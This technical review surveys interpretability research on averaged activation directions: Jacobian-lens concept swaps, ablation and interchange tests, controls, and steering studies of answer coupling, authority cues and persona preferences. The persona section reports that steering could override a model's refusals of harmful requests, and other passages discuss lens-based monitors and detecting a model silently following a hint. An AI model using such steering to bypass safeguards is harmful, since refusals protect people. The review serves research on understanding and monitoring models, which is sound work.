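One experiment applied the same France-to-China swap to prompts such as "the capital of France is" and "most people in France speak", at every token over a range of middle layers. The model then named China's capital, language or continent, depending on the prompt. The swap did not depend on the question, so the averaged direction transferred causally across prompts.

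The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four questions and twelve ordered pairs of concepts, which gave 192 swaps. The answer fitting the new concept became the model's top choice in 76 cases, or 40%. At double strength, the number rose to 101, or 53%.

Success rates varied widely between categories. At normal strength, 42 of 48 country swaps succeeded and none of the 48 number swaps did. Month swaps sometimes succeeded, and animal swaps rarely did. In most failures, the model still gave its original answer, but the new answer had often moved up the ranking. That fits the improvement at double strength and suggests that some swaps were too weak.

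The number words are harder to explain. The model may process small numbers without using these directions, or it may represent them along directions that differ from the lens vectors for number words.

Swaps worked better when the original concept's lens vector had a higher cosine similarity with the activation before the swap. But this similarity was highest for countries and lowest for numbers, so the relationship may mostly reflect differences between the four categories. Earlier, pooling easy and hard tasks produced a misleading correlation in the same way.

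### Unspoken steps in two-hop questions

Gurnee and colleagues also tested 50 prompts in which the model has to work out a concept that appears in neither the question nor the answer, so no word in the prompt gives the model an obvious place to represent it. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. Swapping the spider vector for the ant vector changed the answer from 8 to 6. Such swaps made the expected new answer the model's top-ranked one on 54% of prompts in Claude Haiku 4.5 and on 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

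Alternatively, the spider vector may already contain some of the direction for "8", so that the swap changes the answer directly. If so, swapping "spider" for "ant" should take effect at the same depth as swapping "8" for "6". In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier, by a median of about 17%. The reviewer finds this persuasive, but reports that the two kinds of swap were about equally effective on some prompts in Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. The direct explanation may therefore hold for some prompts in that model.

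Swapping directions also affected the model's plan for a later word. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the direction for "fight" with the one for "light", the ending became "morning light", so the direction for the rhyme word also influenced the word before it.

### Tasks that don't use the lens vector

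Some tasks do not depend on a lens vector even when the readout includes its word. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages, each in a recognisable language that the text never named. For a Spanish passage, they swapped the "Spanish" lens vector for the "French" one at the tokens of the accompanying question. The model then answered "French" when asked for the language, and Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, and it still detected when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish.

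The language's name appeared in the readouts about equally often in all these tasks. A monitor using the lens would have detected "Spanish" each time, but only some of the answers depended on it. *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face, describes this as two routes for using the same fact.

The swap affected only the question, so the model could still have read the language from the passage. But it could also have done this when naming an author, and the swap worked there. In *Steering the Language Axis*, adding a language direction did change the language that models wrote in. The direction that controls the output language is therefore probably different from the lens vector for the language's name.

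Sometimes information doesn't show up in the lens until a question requires it. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a passage with fixed-width lines and break each new line at about the right column. As it did this, the lens showed almost no numbers, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed one answer from 46 to 65. They repeated the test on eleven passages with similar results.

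Removing many lens vectors at once also impaired some tasks much more than others. At each position, Gurnee and colleagues removed the activation's components along the ten most active lens vectors, excluding those for words the model was about to say. Even when they did this over a wide range of layers, Sonnet 4.5 classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. But its accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero.

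### Inside and outside the J-space

A better test of whether the lens finds the directions that matter starts with a concept vector built without the lens. Gurnee and colleagues recorded the activation after the prompt "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the mean activation for 100 other concepts. They then split the resulting vector into the part that the lens vectors could reconstruct and the remainder.

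The vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has entries, so an unrestricted weighted sum of lens vectors could reconstruct almost anything. They therefore allowed only a few lens vectors at a time, all with positive weights. They call the set of activations that such sums can produce the J-space. It is not a subspace in the usual sense, because adding two of its members can require more lens vectors than the limit allows. The "global workspace" in the paper's title refers to a theory of conscious access in the brain, and Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*

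With a limit of 16 lens vectors, the J-space part typically contained only 6–7% of a concept vector's variance. Gurnee and colleagues then asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. At every token, they swapped its choice for another item, using either the J-space part or the rest of the vector at the same overall strength. They ran a similar test on 90 two-hop questions, splitting vectors computed from prompts that implied the same intermediate concept.

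| Part used for the swap | New item among the top five answers | Two-hop answer changed as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with relevant lens coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

*Swap results from Gurnee and colleagues.*

Using the same strength for both parts favours the J-space part in the naming test. The J-space part has 6.5% of the vector's squared length, so it is about a quarter as long as the whole vector, while the remainder is almost as long as the whole. Giving them equal length therefore strengthens the J-space part nearly fourfold relative to the remainder. The gap between 59% and 5% is evidence that J-space directions have more effect per unit of length, but it doesn't measure how much each part contributes to the vector's effect at its natural length.

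The last row of the table is stronger evidence. When Gurnee and colleagues held the activation's coordinates along the relevant lens vectors at their values from an unmodified run, the remainder had almost no effect. The remainder's earlier effect apparently depended on later layers converting it into lens vectors.

The two-hop results are also more informative than the naming results. Lens vectors come from gradients of the logits for words, so they should be good at making a model name something. It is less obvious that they would also affect an answer that requires further reasoning.

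### How many prompts the average needs

Gurnee and colleagues computed lenses from between 1 and 1,000 prompts. The reviewer calls the one-prompt version "pretty respectable". With as few as ten prompts, the lens was better than both the logit lens and the tuned lens, and adding more prompts improved it only modestly.

Using fewer prompts also saves a lot of computation, because each prompt requires one backward pass for every entry of the activation. The reviewer used four prompts for an open Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, and the computation took about an hour on eight H200 processors.

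Gurnee and colleagues don't report the cosine between single-prompt Jacobians and the average. The lens can perform well with ten prompts even if that cosine is modest. For example, suppose the lens vectors for one token, each computed from a single prompt, had a mean pairwise cosine of 0.3. By the averaging formula, a single-prompt vector would have a cosine of 0.55 with the average over unlimited prompts, while an average of ten would have a cosine of 0.90.

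Even a lens computed from a single prompt averages over thousands of pairs of positions, so its performance is weak evidence about how closely the Jacobians for individual positions agree.

### Noisy positions and the J++ lens

Although every Jacobian gets the same weight, those with large entries dominate the average, just as long vectors do when researchers average directions without rescaling them. Early positions also have more influence in this procedure, because the first token of a 128-token passage belongs to 128 pairs of positions and the last token to only one. When Gurnee and colleagues used medians or skipped the first few tokens, the results for Sonnet 4.5 barely changed.

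In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report that noisy gradients at some positions corrupt the average. Their J++ lens divides the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians with learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. The J++ lens found intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens.

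The J++ lens also modifies the gradient calculation and filters out spurious tokens. The modified gradients come from another variant, the R-lens, which the J++ lens also outperformed, so they can't account for the whole improvement. Some of it may come from the filter rather than the clusters.

The learned weights suggest that the main problem with an equal-weight average is that it includes bad measurements. They are weaker evidence that different contexts need different directions for the same concept. The J++ lens ends up with one linear map per layer, so it can't represent such differences. Testing for them would require keeping the clusters' maps separate and checking whether each works better on its own cluster than on the others.

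According to the reviewer, noise matters more for interventions than for readouts. Removing a noisy lens vector removes only part of the concept, and adding a large multiple of the vector scales up its error too. Doubling the strength of a swap can help when the original was too weak, but it can also cause more unrelated damage.

### Concepts longer than one token

The lens has a vector for a concept only if the concept has a single-token name. In one test, "blackmail" appeared only as "black", and "photosynthesis" appeared as "phot". A reader can sometimes guess the full word, but swapping the vector for a fragment is much less effective than swapping the vector for a whole concept.

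To extend the method, Gurnee and colleagues used a connection between averaged gradients and linear classifiers. Suppose the activations x are normally distributed with mean μ and covariance Σ. For any smooth function g of the activation, Stein's lemma gives

E[∇g(x)] = Σ⁻¹E[g(x)(x − μ)].

Now let g(x) be the probability that the next word is w. The average on the right is then proportional to μ_w − μ, where μ_w is the mean activation just before w. The averaged gradient therefore points along

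Σ⁻¹(μ_w − μ).

This has the same form as the best linear classifier in the earlier example with two noisy entries. In this idealised case, averaging gradients and training a classifier to recognise when w comes next would give the same direction. Real activations aren't normally distributed, and the next word depends on more than one activation, so the two directions can differ.

The template lens computes the second formula directly, with a small correction that keeps the inverse stable. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude write short passages leading up to each of about 12,700 common words, then averaged the activations at the ends of each word's passages. Swapping the template vector for Tchaikovsky with Beethoven's changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from "Russian" to "German". The two lenses performed similarly on one-token concepts, but the Jacobian lens became much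 less successful as concepts got longer, while the template lens worked about equally well for concepts of one to four tokens.

Swaps with template vectors were about as effective as swaps with averaged gradients, even though template vectors include a correction for noise that was expected to make a difference in means worse for steering. However, the template lens sometimes jumps ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens tends to do.

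Even whole-word vectors leave out relationships between concepts. A readout containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't specify that the spider has eight legs.

### Weak readouts in early layers

In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, most readouts are noise. The model may not yet have computed anything it could put into words, or the information may be there but the averaged Jacobian may poorly approximate the effect of so many later layers.

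Results from other versions of the lens suggest that the method causes at least some of the unclear readouts in early layers. The R-lens treats certain nonlinear factors as constants when it computes gradients, but leaves the model's activations and output unchanged. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of lenses for open models, reports that this gives cleaner readouts in early layers. If the early activations contained nothing to read, changing only the gradient calculation shouldn't help. But cleaner readouts could contain information that later layers don't use, so early-layer swaps would be a better test.

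### Replications on open models

The reviewer, working with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, reproduced the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B with a lens computed from 25 prompts. They skipped the first four tokens of each prompt because the activation vectors there were unusually long. The reviewer concludes that the lens is useful for suggesting hypotheses about a model's behaviour but less useful for confirming them, and expects many false positives.

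In a comment on the review, a reader reports testing this on Qwen2.5-7B by using the lens to detect when the model had silently followed a hint. On control inputs without a hint, the lens stayed near chance, so the expected false positives didn't appear. It scored 0.746 on held-out data, compared with 0.690 for a classifier that only counted words. The difference was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance, so a monitor would have gained little from the model's activations in this test.

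*J-Lens a Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports worse results from two small, old models. The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 tested layers of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium. The main measure was how highly each lens ranked the model's next token. Gurnee and colleagues also found the Jacobian lens worse on this measure. But it was also worse at predicting the following five tokens, and that result is harder to dismiss because the lens averages over effects on later positions.

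In GPT-2 small, skipping the first 32 tokens of each passage improved the correct token's typical rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408, still far behind the logit lens. Skipping tokens had only a small effect in Sonnet 4.5, so the importance of this setting may depend on the model. The replication did not test intermediate concepts or swaps, and the logit lens is known to work unusually well on GPT-2.

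*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) repeats the swap experiments on three open models. In a Qwen model, swapping a concept across different questions succeeded in 42% of 192 trials, close to the original 40%. Two-hop swaps succeeded 52% of the time, slightly below the original range. The other two models had success rates of 38% and 13% on the swaps across questions, and 29% and 6% on the two-hop swaps.

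Gurnee and colleagues had also found that telling a Claude model to think about a concept while it copied an unrelated sentence made the concept appear in the lens. The same instruction had almost no effect in any of the three open models, including the Qwen model in which the swaps worked.

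## Testing whether an averaged direction controls behaviour

The concept swaps tested whether a direction built from many prompts could change the model's answer to a new prompt. Researchers can test any averaged direction in a similar way by computing the average on some tasks, intervening along it on others, and measuring how much the model's behaviour changes. To interpret that change, they also need to know what effect the same intervention has along other directions, and what else the intervention changes in the model.

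### Choosing an intervention

Steering tests whether adding the direction to a model's activations is enough to change its behaviour. Adding a large multiple of the direction can produce activations that never occur in normal use, so a success is weak evidence about how the unmodified model works.

Ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on the component along the direction. Setting that component to zero can be unnatural too, because its usual value may be far from zero. Mean ablation instead replaces it with m, its average over ordinary text. For an activation h and a direction u of length one,

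h′ = h − (h·u − m)u.

If h is (2, 1, 4), u is (1, 0, 0) and m is 1.5, the new activation is (1.5, 1, 4).

Interchange replaces the component with the value z that the model produced on another prompt:

h′ = h + (z − h·u)u.

Interchange replaces only the activation's component along u, whereas patching replaces the whole activation. Because z comes from a real run, interchange is the best of these tests of whether natural variation along u affects the behaviour.

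### Controls stricter than a random direction

Most studies compare their direction with a random one. This is a weak test because a random direction largely misses the small part of the space where activations vary. In Armstrong's study of yes/no answers, the variance along the averaged direction was 1.8 to 63 times the variance along a typical direction, depending on the instruction-tuned model. Ablating the averaged direction therefore removed more variation from the activations than ablating a random one did, which could explain part of the difference in their effects.

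In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) used stricter controls. They gave models a false claim, such as that grass is purple, and varied only how authoritative it sounded, describing it as definite in one prompt and as an unverified rumour in another. The difference in mean activations between the two kinds of prompt gave an authority direction.

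Each covariance-matched control was the difference between two real activations, with its component along the authority direction removed and the rest scaled to length one. Each spectrum-matched control was a random mix of the main directions of variation, with more weight on those along which activations vary more. Interchange along random directions had almost no effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, interchange along the authority direction had 2.9 times the effect of the strongest covariance-matched control, but only 1.2 times that of the strongest spectrum-matched control.

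Another control repeats the whole extraction with shuffled labels. Shih and colleagues added further directions to the authority direction at each layer. On facts they had not used to find the directions, the average effect of a swap rose from 33% of the natural difference with one direction to 84% with four. But when they shuffled the labels and rebuilt the directions, two directions did at least as well as the real pair in all 99 draws, and four did at least as well as the real four in 66 of 99. The rise is therefore not good evidence that authority occupies several dimensions, since swapping more of the activation probably transfers more of the other prompt's behaviour whether or not the added directions are related to authority.

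If a direction taken from other tasks has no effect, the researcher should check that the target task's own direction works under the same intervention. Without this control, the failure could be due to intervening at the wrong layer or too weakly.

An intervention can also remove a behaviour by damaging the model. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* recommends checking for this with small versions of popular benchmarks and with perplexity on good text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A value of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

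A test of whether a direction controls a behaviour must measure that behaviour. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four models while they either answered questionnaires about taking risks or performed tasks that involved risk. Largely separate directions affected the questionnaire answers and the task behaviour, so a direction that changes how a model describes itself may not change its decisions.

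### Removing the influence of an earlier answer

Armstrong reports the clearest success for an averaged direction. The study measured how a model's answer to one yes/no question affects its answer to another about the same subject, such as "Is chess a sport?" followed by "Is chess dangerous?" It covered 120 subjects, split equally among activities, foods, animals and social groups. Each category had six questions, which gives 30 ordered pairs per subject and 3,600 in total.

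For each pair, Armstrong wrote the model's first answer as either "Yes" or "No" and compared the log-odds of "Yes" on the second question. The difference is the coupling:

coupling = log-odds after "Yes" − log-odds after "No".

If the log-odds are 1.5 after "Yes" and 0.5 after "No", the coupling is 1. A negative coupling means that a first "Yes" makes a second "Yes" less likely. The two conversations differ in one token, so that token must cause the whole difference in log-odds.

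The correlation given earlier, 0.43 to 0.85 between the cosine of two questions' directions and their coupling, comes from 22 models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters. Similar questions might have similar directions and also influence each other more, even if neither causes the other. After Armstrong controlled for the similarity of the questions' wording and of the activations before the answer, the correlation was still 0.27 to 0.68.

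For the ablation test, Armstrong averaged the "Yes" minus "No" directions at each layer over all the questions for half the subjects, and took the test pairs from the other half. Armstrong applied the ablation at every token, over the range of layers where later tokens pick up information about the first answer, then fitted a line through the origin to the couplings after ablation against those before it. A slope of 1 would mean that the ablation changed nothing, and a slope of 0 would mean that it removed the coupling.

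| Models | Coupling left after ablating the average | Coupling left after ablating a random direction |
|---|---|---|
| 19 instruction-tuned models | −3% to 15% | 75% to 106% |
| 3 base models | −15% to 15% | not measured |

*Results from Armstrong on subjects held out from the average.*

When Armstrong also divided the pairs by the model's confidence in its second answer, the largest share left in any group was 17%.

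The ablation was tested on new subjects but reused the question wordings, so it didn't leave out whole topics. For example, "Is darts a sport?" could contribute to the direction used on "Is chess a sport?" In another experiment, which did leave out whole topics, Armstrong averaged the directions from three groups, such as foods, animals and social groups, and split each direction from the fourth group into a part along that average and a remainder. Adding the part along the average at a single layer had more effect than adding the remainder in 21 of the 22 models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the part along the average reproduced 32% of the coupling and the remainder reproduced 6%. The exception was Gemma-2-27B, where the figures were 12% and 15%.

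The conversations differ only in whether they contain "Yes" or "No", so any intervention that erases that difference throughout the model must remove the coupling. The result is still informative because one direction per layer is enough, and that direction is largely the same for chess and for tomatoes. The direction may just record which word came before, so the result doesn't show that the model has a concept of being committed to an answer.

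### The same direction with opposite effects

One direction carried the influence of the first answer, but adding it did not change every second answer the same way. Armstrong added a fixed-size step along the averaged direction and recorded the change in the second answer. The step made "Yes" less likely for 0–21% of questions in the three base models, 14–49% in their instruction-tuned versions, and 96% in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later release built on one of the same base models.

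An averaged direction can pass an ablation test and still be a poor way to steer. Suppose a step along it raises the log-odds of "Yes" by 2 for one question and lowers them by 1 for another. Removing the direction takes both effects to zero, but adding it moves the two answers in opposite directions, which the mean effect of +0.5 hides.

The sign of a coupling can even depend on the system prompt. When Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 played a person answering an opinion survey, 12% of its couplings were positive, compared with 81% when it played a helpful assistant. The cosine between directions still predicted the coupling, with a correlation of 0.60, so the directions remained informative even though later layers used them differently.

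Armstrong found further evidence that the later layers matter more than the strength of the original signal. The coupling barely correlated with how far the first answer moved the activation along the average (−0.14 to 0.29). It correlated much more strongly with the effect of a fixed step on the second question (0.40 to 0.95 in 19 of the 20 models tested).

### The cost of removing the average

Ablating the averaged direction at every token raised perplexity by at most 9% in 14 of the 19 instruction-tuned models. But it raised perplexity by 81% in Qwen3-32B and by a factor of 15 in Gemma-2-27B, whose score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell by 23 points.

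Most of the damage came from changing the first token. Many models direct a large share of their attention to the first token and have very large activations there, which seem to act as a fixed bias. When Armstrong left that token unchanged, the ablation still removed the coupling, and perplexity rose by at most 1.3% in 18 models and by 10% in Gemma-2-27B. Weakening the ablation or applying it to fewer layers did not prevent the damage.

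Intervening tended to have the largest side effects when the averaged direction lined up with the axis along which activations on ordinary text vary most. A researcher can check for this beforehand by computing the cosine between the two, and a high value suggests that the average contains something the model uses for many other purposes.

Another side effect did not show up in perplexity. With the first token spared, Qwen3-1.7B kept only 60% of its answers to questions asked on their own and Qwen3-4B kept 66%, although perplexity rose by no more than 1.3% in either model. The average seems to include part of these two models' general tendency to answer yes or no. Sixteen of the 19 models kept at least 90% of their answers.

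### A task average that failed on its own questions

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) reports directions that worked very well for individual questions but did not work at all when averaged. The study used 25 tasks, including arithmetic, logic puzzles and film recommendations.

They had a model reason step by step about a question, and saved its activation at each token it wrote. They then asked the same question with an instruction to answer immediately, and patched in one saved activation at the last prompt token. They labelled that activation "recovering" if the model answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. On average, 17% of the activations from Llama-3.1-8B and 28% of those from Qwen2.5-7B were recovering.

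For each question, they averaged the recovering activations to get c⁺ and the failed ones to get c⁻. The question's direction was

d = c⁺ − 0.5c⁻.

Before the model began its immediate answer to a question, the researchers rotated the activation at the last prompt token to point along d, the direction for that question, without changing its length. To test for a shared direction, they averaged d over the questions in a task and rotated the activation towards that average instead.

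| Condition | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 46% | 52% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 69% | 77% |
| Question's own direction | 85% | 86% |
| Question's failed mean, c⁻ | 9% | 16% |
| Task average | 46% | 50% |

*Mean accuracy over 25 tasks, from Mehrafarin and Konstas.*

The averaged direction failed even though the test questions were among those used to compute it. Applying it to other tasks gave worse results. In Qwen, the averaged direction from one task lowered accuracy on another in 465 of 600 ordered pairs of tasks, by a mean of 18 points in those pairs.

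Labelling an activation as recovering requires the correct answer, so each direction contains information from the answer key. Nobody could therefore get the 85% accuracy on new questions this way. Mehrafarin and Konstas also trained a model to predict the direction from the immediate-answer prompt alone, and its predictions did not improve accuracy.

### Why the probes transferred and the average did not

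Probes that separated recovering from failed activations transferred between tasks, but fairly weakly. In both models, a probe trained on one task and tested on another scored above chance in 587 of the 600 pairs. The mean AUROC between tasks was 0.66 for Llama and 0.63 for Qwen, compared with 0.84 and 0.80 within a task. Control probes that could use only a token's position scored 0.52 and 0.51, so position doesn't explain the transfer.

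Mehrafarin and Konstas conclude that the direction that leads a model to solve a question is specific to that question. Their experiments don't establish why, but a likely reason is that the probes detect whether an activation contains a usable answer, while the intervention has to supply the right answer.

Suppose an activation has three entries. The first is the same in every case, the second encodes "Yes" or "No", and the third is 1 when the model is ready to answer. Recovering activations (c⁺) are (4, 1, 1) when the answer is "Yes" and (4, −1, 1) when it is "No". Failed activations (c⁻) are (4, 0, 0). A probe on the third entry separates recovering from failed activations on every question. The directions c⁺ − 0.5c⁻ are (2, 1, 1) and (2, −1, 1), and their average is (2, 0, 1). This average still includes the readiness that the probe detects, but the entry that encodes the answer is now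 0.

The results for individual tasks fit this explanation. On Boolean expressions, where the answer is true or false, Llama's accuracy was 58% without intervention, 100% with each question's own direction and 54% with the average. The average helped substantially on only two tasks, raising Llama's accuracy from 0% to 48% on multistep arithmetic and from 9% to 32% on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Qwen had similar gains. On these tasks a model can improve by writing out the calculation instead of guessing, and that first step is the same for every question.

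The intervention may also have been a poor test of the average. A full rotation gives every question in a task the same direction at the last prompt token, which erases most of what the activation there contained about the particular question. In Llama this happened at layer 29 of 32, so the model had little opportunity to recover that information before the first token of the answer. Adding the average to the existing activation instead would preserve the question's own information. Mehrafarin and Konstas varied the angle of rotation only for the questions' own directions, not for the average.

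High cosines would not have predicted the failure. The recovering means of two Llama questions from the same task typically had a cosine of 0.83. By the formula for averages, the mean of many such vectors would have a cosine of about √0.83, or 0.91, with each of them. But the recovering and failed means of a single question had a cosine of 0.89, and rotating to the failed mean instead of the recovering one lowered accuracy from 80% to 9%. Most of the similarity came from what all the activations had in common, while the answer depended on the small part that differed.

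### Near-perfect decoding with little control

In the authority experiments, Shih and colleagues computed authority directions from prompts where the claim was true and so agreed with the model's memory. They tested these directions on false claims, where the model had to follow either the claim or its memory. A direction from one kind of fact predicted authority on another kind almost perfectly but hardly affected the model's choice.

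Steering with the direction worked within a single kind of fact. On questions about colours, steering Qwen2.5-7B towards high authority made it follow 76% of low-authority false claims, up from 14%. Steering it the other way made it follow 6% of high-authority ones, down from 90%.

They also swapped the components along the direction between high- and low-authority versions of the same prompt, at eight layers in turn. Their score, gap closure, adds the effects of the two swaps and divides the sum by the original gap. For example, if swapping moved the rates from 14% to 40% and from 90% to 64%, gap closure would be (26 + 26)/76, or 68%. A complete reversal would score 200%. Gap closure was 68% in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. In Qwen, a swap moved the model on average about a third of the way to the other version's rate.

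The directions had much less effect on other facts. The table shows gap closure in Qwen for colours and the materials objects are made of.

| Facts tested | Direction from the same facts | Direction from the other facts |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | 74% | 21% |
| Materials | 57% | 9% |

*From Shih and colleagues. The colour figures come from a separate run from the 68% above.*

For materials, the imported direction was only slightly better than the strongest covariance-matched control, which closed 4% of the gap.

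The contrast was sharpest for directions imported between facts about countries and facts about US states. These directions separated high- from low-authority prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.995 at every layer, but the largest effect of swapping along them was 0.014 one way and 0.038 the other, compared with natural authority gaps of 0.454 and 0.492. These swaps changed one layer at a time. Single-layer swaps had smaller effects on colours too, and Shih and colleagues leave open whether swaps at several layers would work for countries and states.

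An imported direction can decode well but control behaviour weakly when its cosine with the task's own direction is less than 1. Suppose high- and low-authority activations differ by a distance D along the task's own direction, and the imported direction has a cosine of c with it. The two kinds of activation then differ by cD along the imported direction. A swap moves the activation by that distance along the imported direction, but only a fraction c of the movement lies along the task's own direction, so the useful change is c²D.

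If c = 0.4 and D is ten standard deviations of noise, the scores are four standard deviations apart and the AUROC is 0.998, but the swap moves the activation only 16% of the way. The imported directions in the table had 15% and 29% of the effect of the tasks' own directions, which would correspond to cosines of about 0.4 and 0.5. This may explain the weaker effects, but Shih and colleagues did not test it. If it is right, steering harder along an imported direction would make up some of the loss, but would also push the activation further in irrelevant directions.

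The values along the directions transferred better than the directions themselves. Shih and colleagues closed 68% of the gap when they kept the materials direction but inserted values from colour prompts, and 8% when they assigned the values without regard to authority. Average high and low values worked about as well as values from individual prompts, so the swap apparently transferred little more than whether the claim had high or low authority.

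For this behaviour, directions transferred more easily between ways of signalling authority than between kinds of fact. On colour questions, a direction taken from prompts with one signal of authority (confident wording, credible sources, cited evidence or general agreement) mostly worked on prompts with the others.

### One vector for four tasks

Averaging directions assumes that if each direction produces an effect, their average will produce what those effects have in common, and that scaling up the average will produce more of it. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, constructed vectors that violate both assumptions.

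Hewitt used gradient descent to find a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending on the vector's length. At one length, for example, it produces negative sentiment. In another experiment, two vectors each steer towards a different task, but their sum steers towards an unrelated one. Their average is half their sum, so doubling it would produce the unrelated behaviour too.

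Small pushes can't behave like this, because their effects are approximately linear. Larger pushes can move neurons past the thresholds at which they switch on. If x is the distance moved along a direction, three neurons that respond to it at different thresholds can together compute

max(0, x − 1) − 2·max(0, x − 2) + max(0, x − 3).

This is 0 up to x = 1, rises to 1 at x = 2, and is 0 again from x = 3 onwards. Another three neurons could produce a different effect around x = 6. Similarly, if a neuron switches on only when its combined input exceeds 1.5, two vectors that contribute 1 each will switch it on together but not separately.

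One objection is that these vectors are artificial, because Hewitt searched for them and nothing suggests that averaging ordinary differences in means would produce one by accident. Hewitt replies that means of activations in high-dimensional spaces are odd objects too, and that vectors found by gradient descent steer better. He argues that anyone who considers some vectors natural and others not should define the difference precisely.

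The experiments show that linearity can fail in language models, so a researcher can't infer the effect of an averaged direction from tests of the individual directions, or its effect at one strength from a test at another. The experiments don't measure how often linearity fails for the averages people actually use.

Successful steering is also weak evidence about what a model represents. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, decomposed steering vectors for 950 concepts into the features of a sparse autoencoder. The feature for the intended concept was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases. The autoencoder may have caused some of these failures by splitting a concept across several features, but the result is a reason not to treat a vector that produces a behaviour as the model's own representation of it.

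### A preference direction across personas

A direction found in a single setting, without averaging, can also control behaviour in other settings. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) repeatedly offered a model two tasks and recorded which it chose. They used these choices to score how much the model preferred each task, and trained a linear probe to predict the scores from its activations. They collected the training data with the model in its default role as a helpful assistant, then tested the probe while the model played other personas.

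The hardest case was an evil persona, whose preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's. A probe that only predicted the assistant's preferences should have done about equally badly. The probe's predictions instead had a correlation of +0.24 with the evil persona's preferences, which is better than that baseline but still accounts for only about 6% of the variation.

The probe's ranking of harmful and harmless tasks also changed with the persona. In Gemma 3 27B, the probe scored harmless tasks higher for the assistant and harmful tasks higher for the evil persona. A probe on a separate text encoder, given the same conversations, scored harmless tasks higher for both personas, so the text alone can't easily explain the reversal.

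Steering worked much better than prediction. Gilg and colleagues added the direction to the tokens describing one task and subtracted it from those describing the other. Across six personas, this moved the probability of choosing the favoured task from about 5% at one extreme to 95% at the other. Random directions of the same length had no effect on the assistant's choices. The large effect may be partly due to the design, because steering only has to change which of two tasks ranks higher, whereas the prediction test requires ordering 1,000 tasks.

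The effect of steering along the direction still depended on the persona. In open-ended conversation, it made the evil persona more evil but had no measurable effect on how evil the assistant was. Steering could also override the model's refusal of harmful requests. Gilg and colleagues conclude that personas share some information about preferences, but they found no clear sign of a single set of preferences underlying all personas. Steering could make the model choose tasks that conflicted with its persona, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that the direction represents obedience to the persona prompt.

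### What went into each direction

The studies built their directions from different things, which probably explains much of the disagreement between their results.

| Study | Source of the direction | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong | "Yes" minus "No", averaged over many questions | New subjects | Ablation removed most of the influence |
| Mehrafarin and Konstas | Activations that led to correct answers, averaged over a task | The same questions | No overall gain |
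| Shih and colleagues | High minus low authority, for one kind of fact | Another kind of fact | 15–29% of the effect of the task's own direction |
| Gilg and colleagues | Preferences of the default assistant | Six other personas | Strong control of choices |

*Only the first two directions are averages over separately computed directions. The figures for Shih and colleagues cover colours and materials.*

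One explanation is that averaging works when every case needs the same change. Armstrong's directions all represent the same change, a "Yes" in place of a "No", so averaging preserves it. The directions from Mehrafarin and Konstas have to lead to different answers, so averaging removes the differences between them, which matter most.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved a small Qwen model's mathematics by editing its weights. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, 2026) shows that the edit amounts to steering along one fixed direction, with a strength that depends on the current activation. Astra built the direction from short synthetic texts with and without repetition, because the small model often got stuck in loops. Stopping a loop, unlike supplying an answer, requires much the same change in every problem.

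The choice of intervention is another possible explanation. Ablation removes a direction's effect whatever its sign, which suits Armstrong's average. Interchange penalises an imperfect cosine twice, which may have made the authority directions look less shared than they are. Stronger steering can compensate for a poor cosine, as it may have done for the personas. Armstrong used versions of all three interventions on the same average. But the four studies differ in both their tasks and their main interventions, so comparing them can't separate the effect of the intervention from that of the task.

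Agreement between the directions is another possible explanation, since Braun and colleagues found that averaged directions steer better when the activation differences being averaged have higher cosine similarity to one another. The raw cosine similarities in the study by Mehrafarin and Konstas aren't enough to test this explanation, because a component common to all the activations inflates them.

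A simple experiment could test the explanation based on different answers. It would split the questions in a yes/no task by their correct answer and average the directions from Mehrafarin and Konstas within each group. If the directions mostly encode the answer, the average from the "Yes" questions should make the model answer "Yes" to every question, including those whose correct answer is "No".
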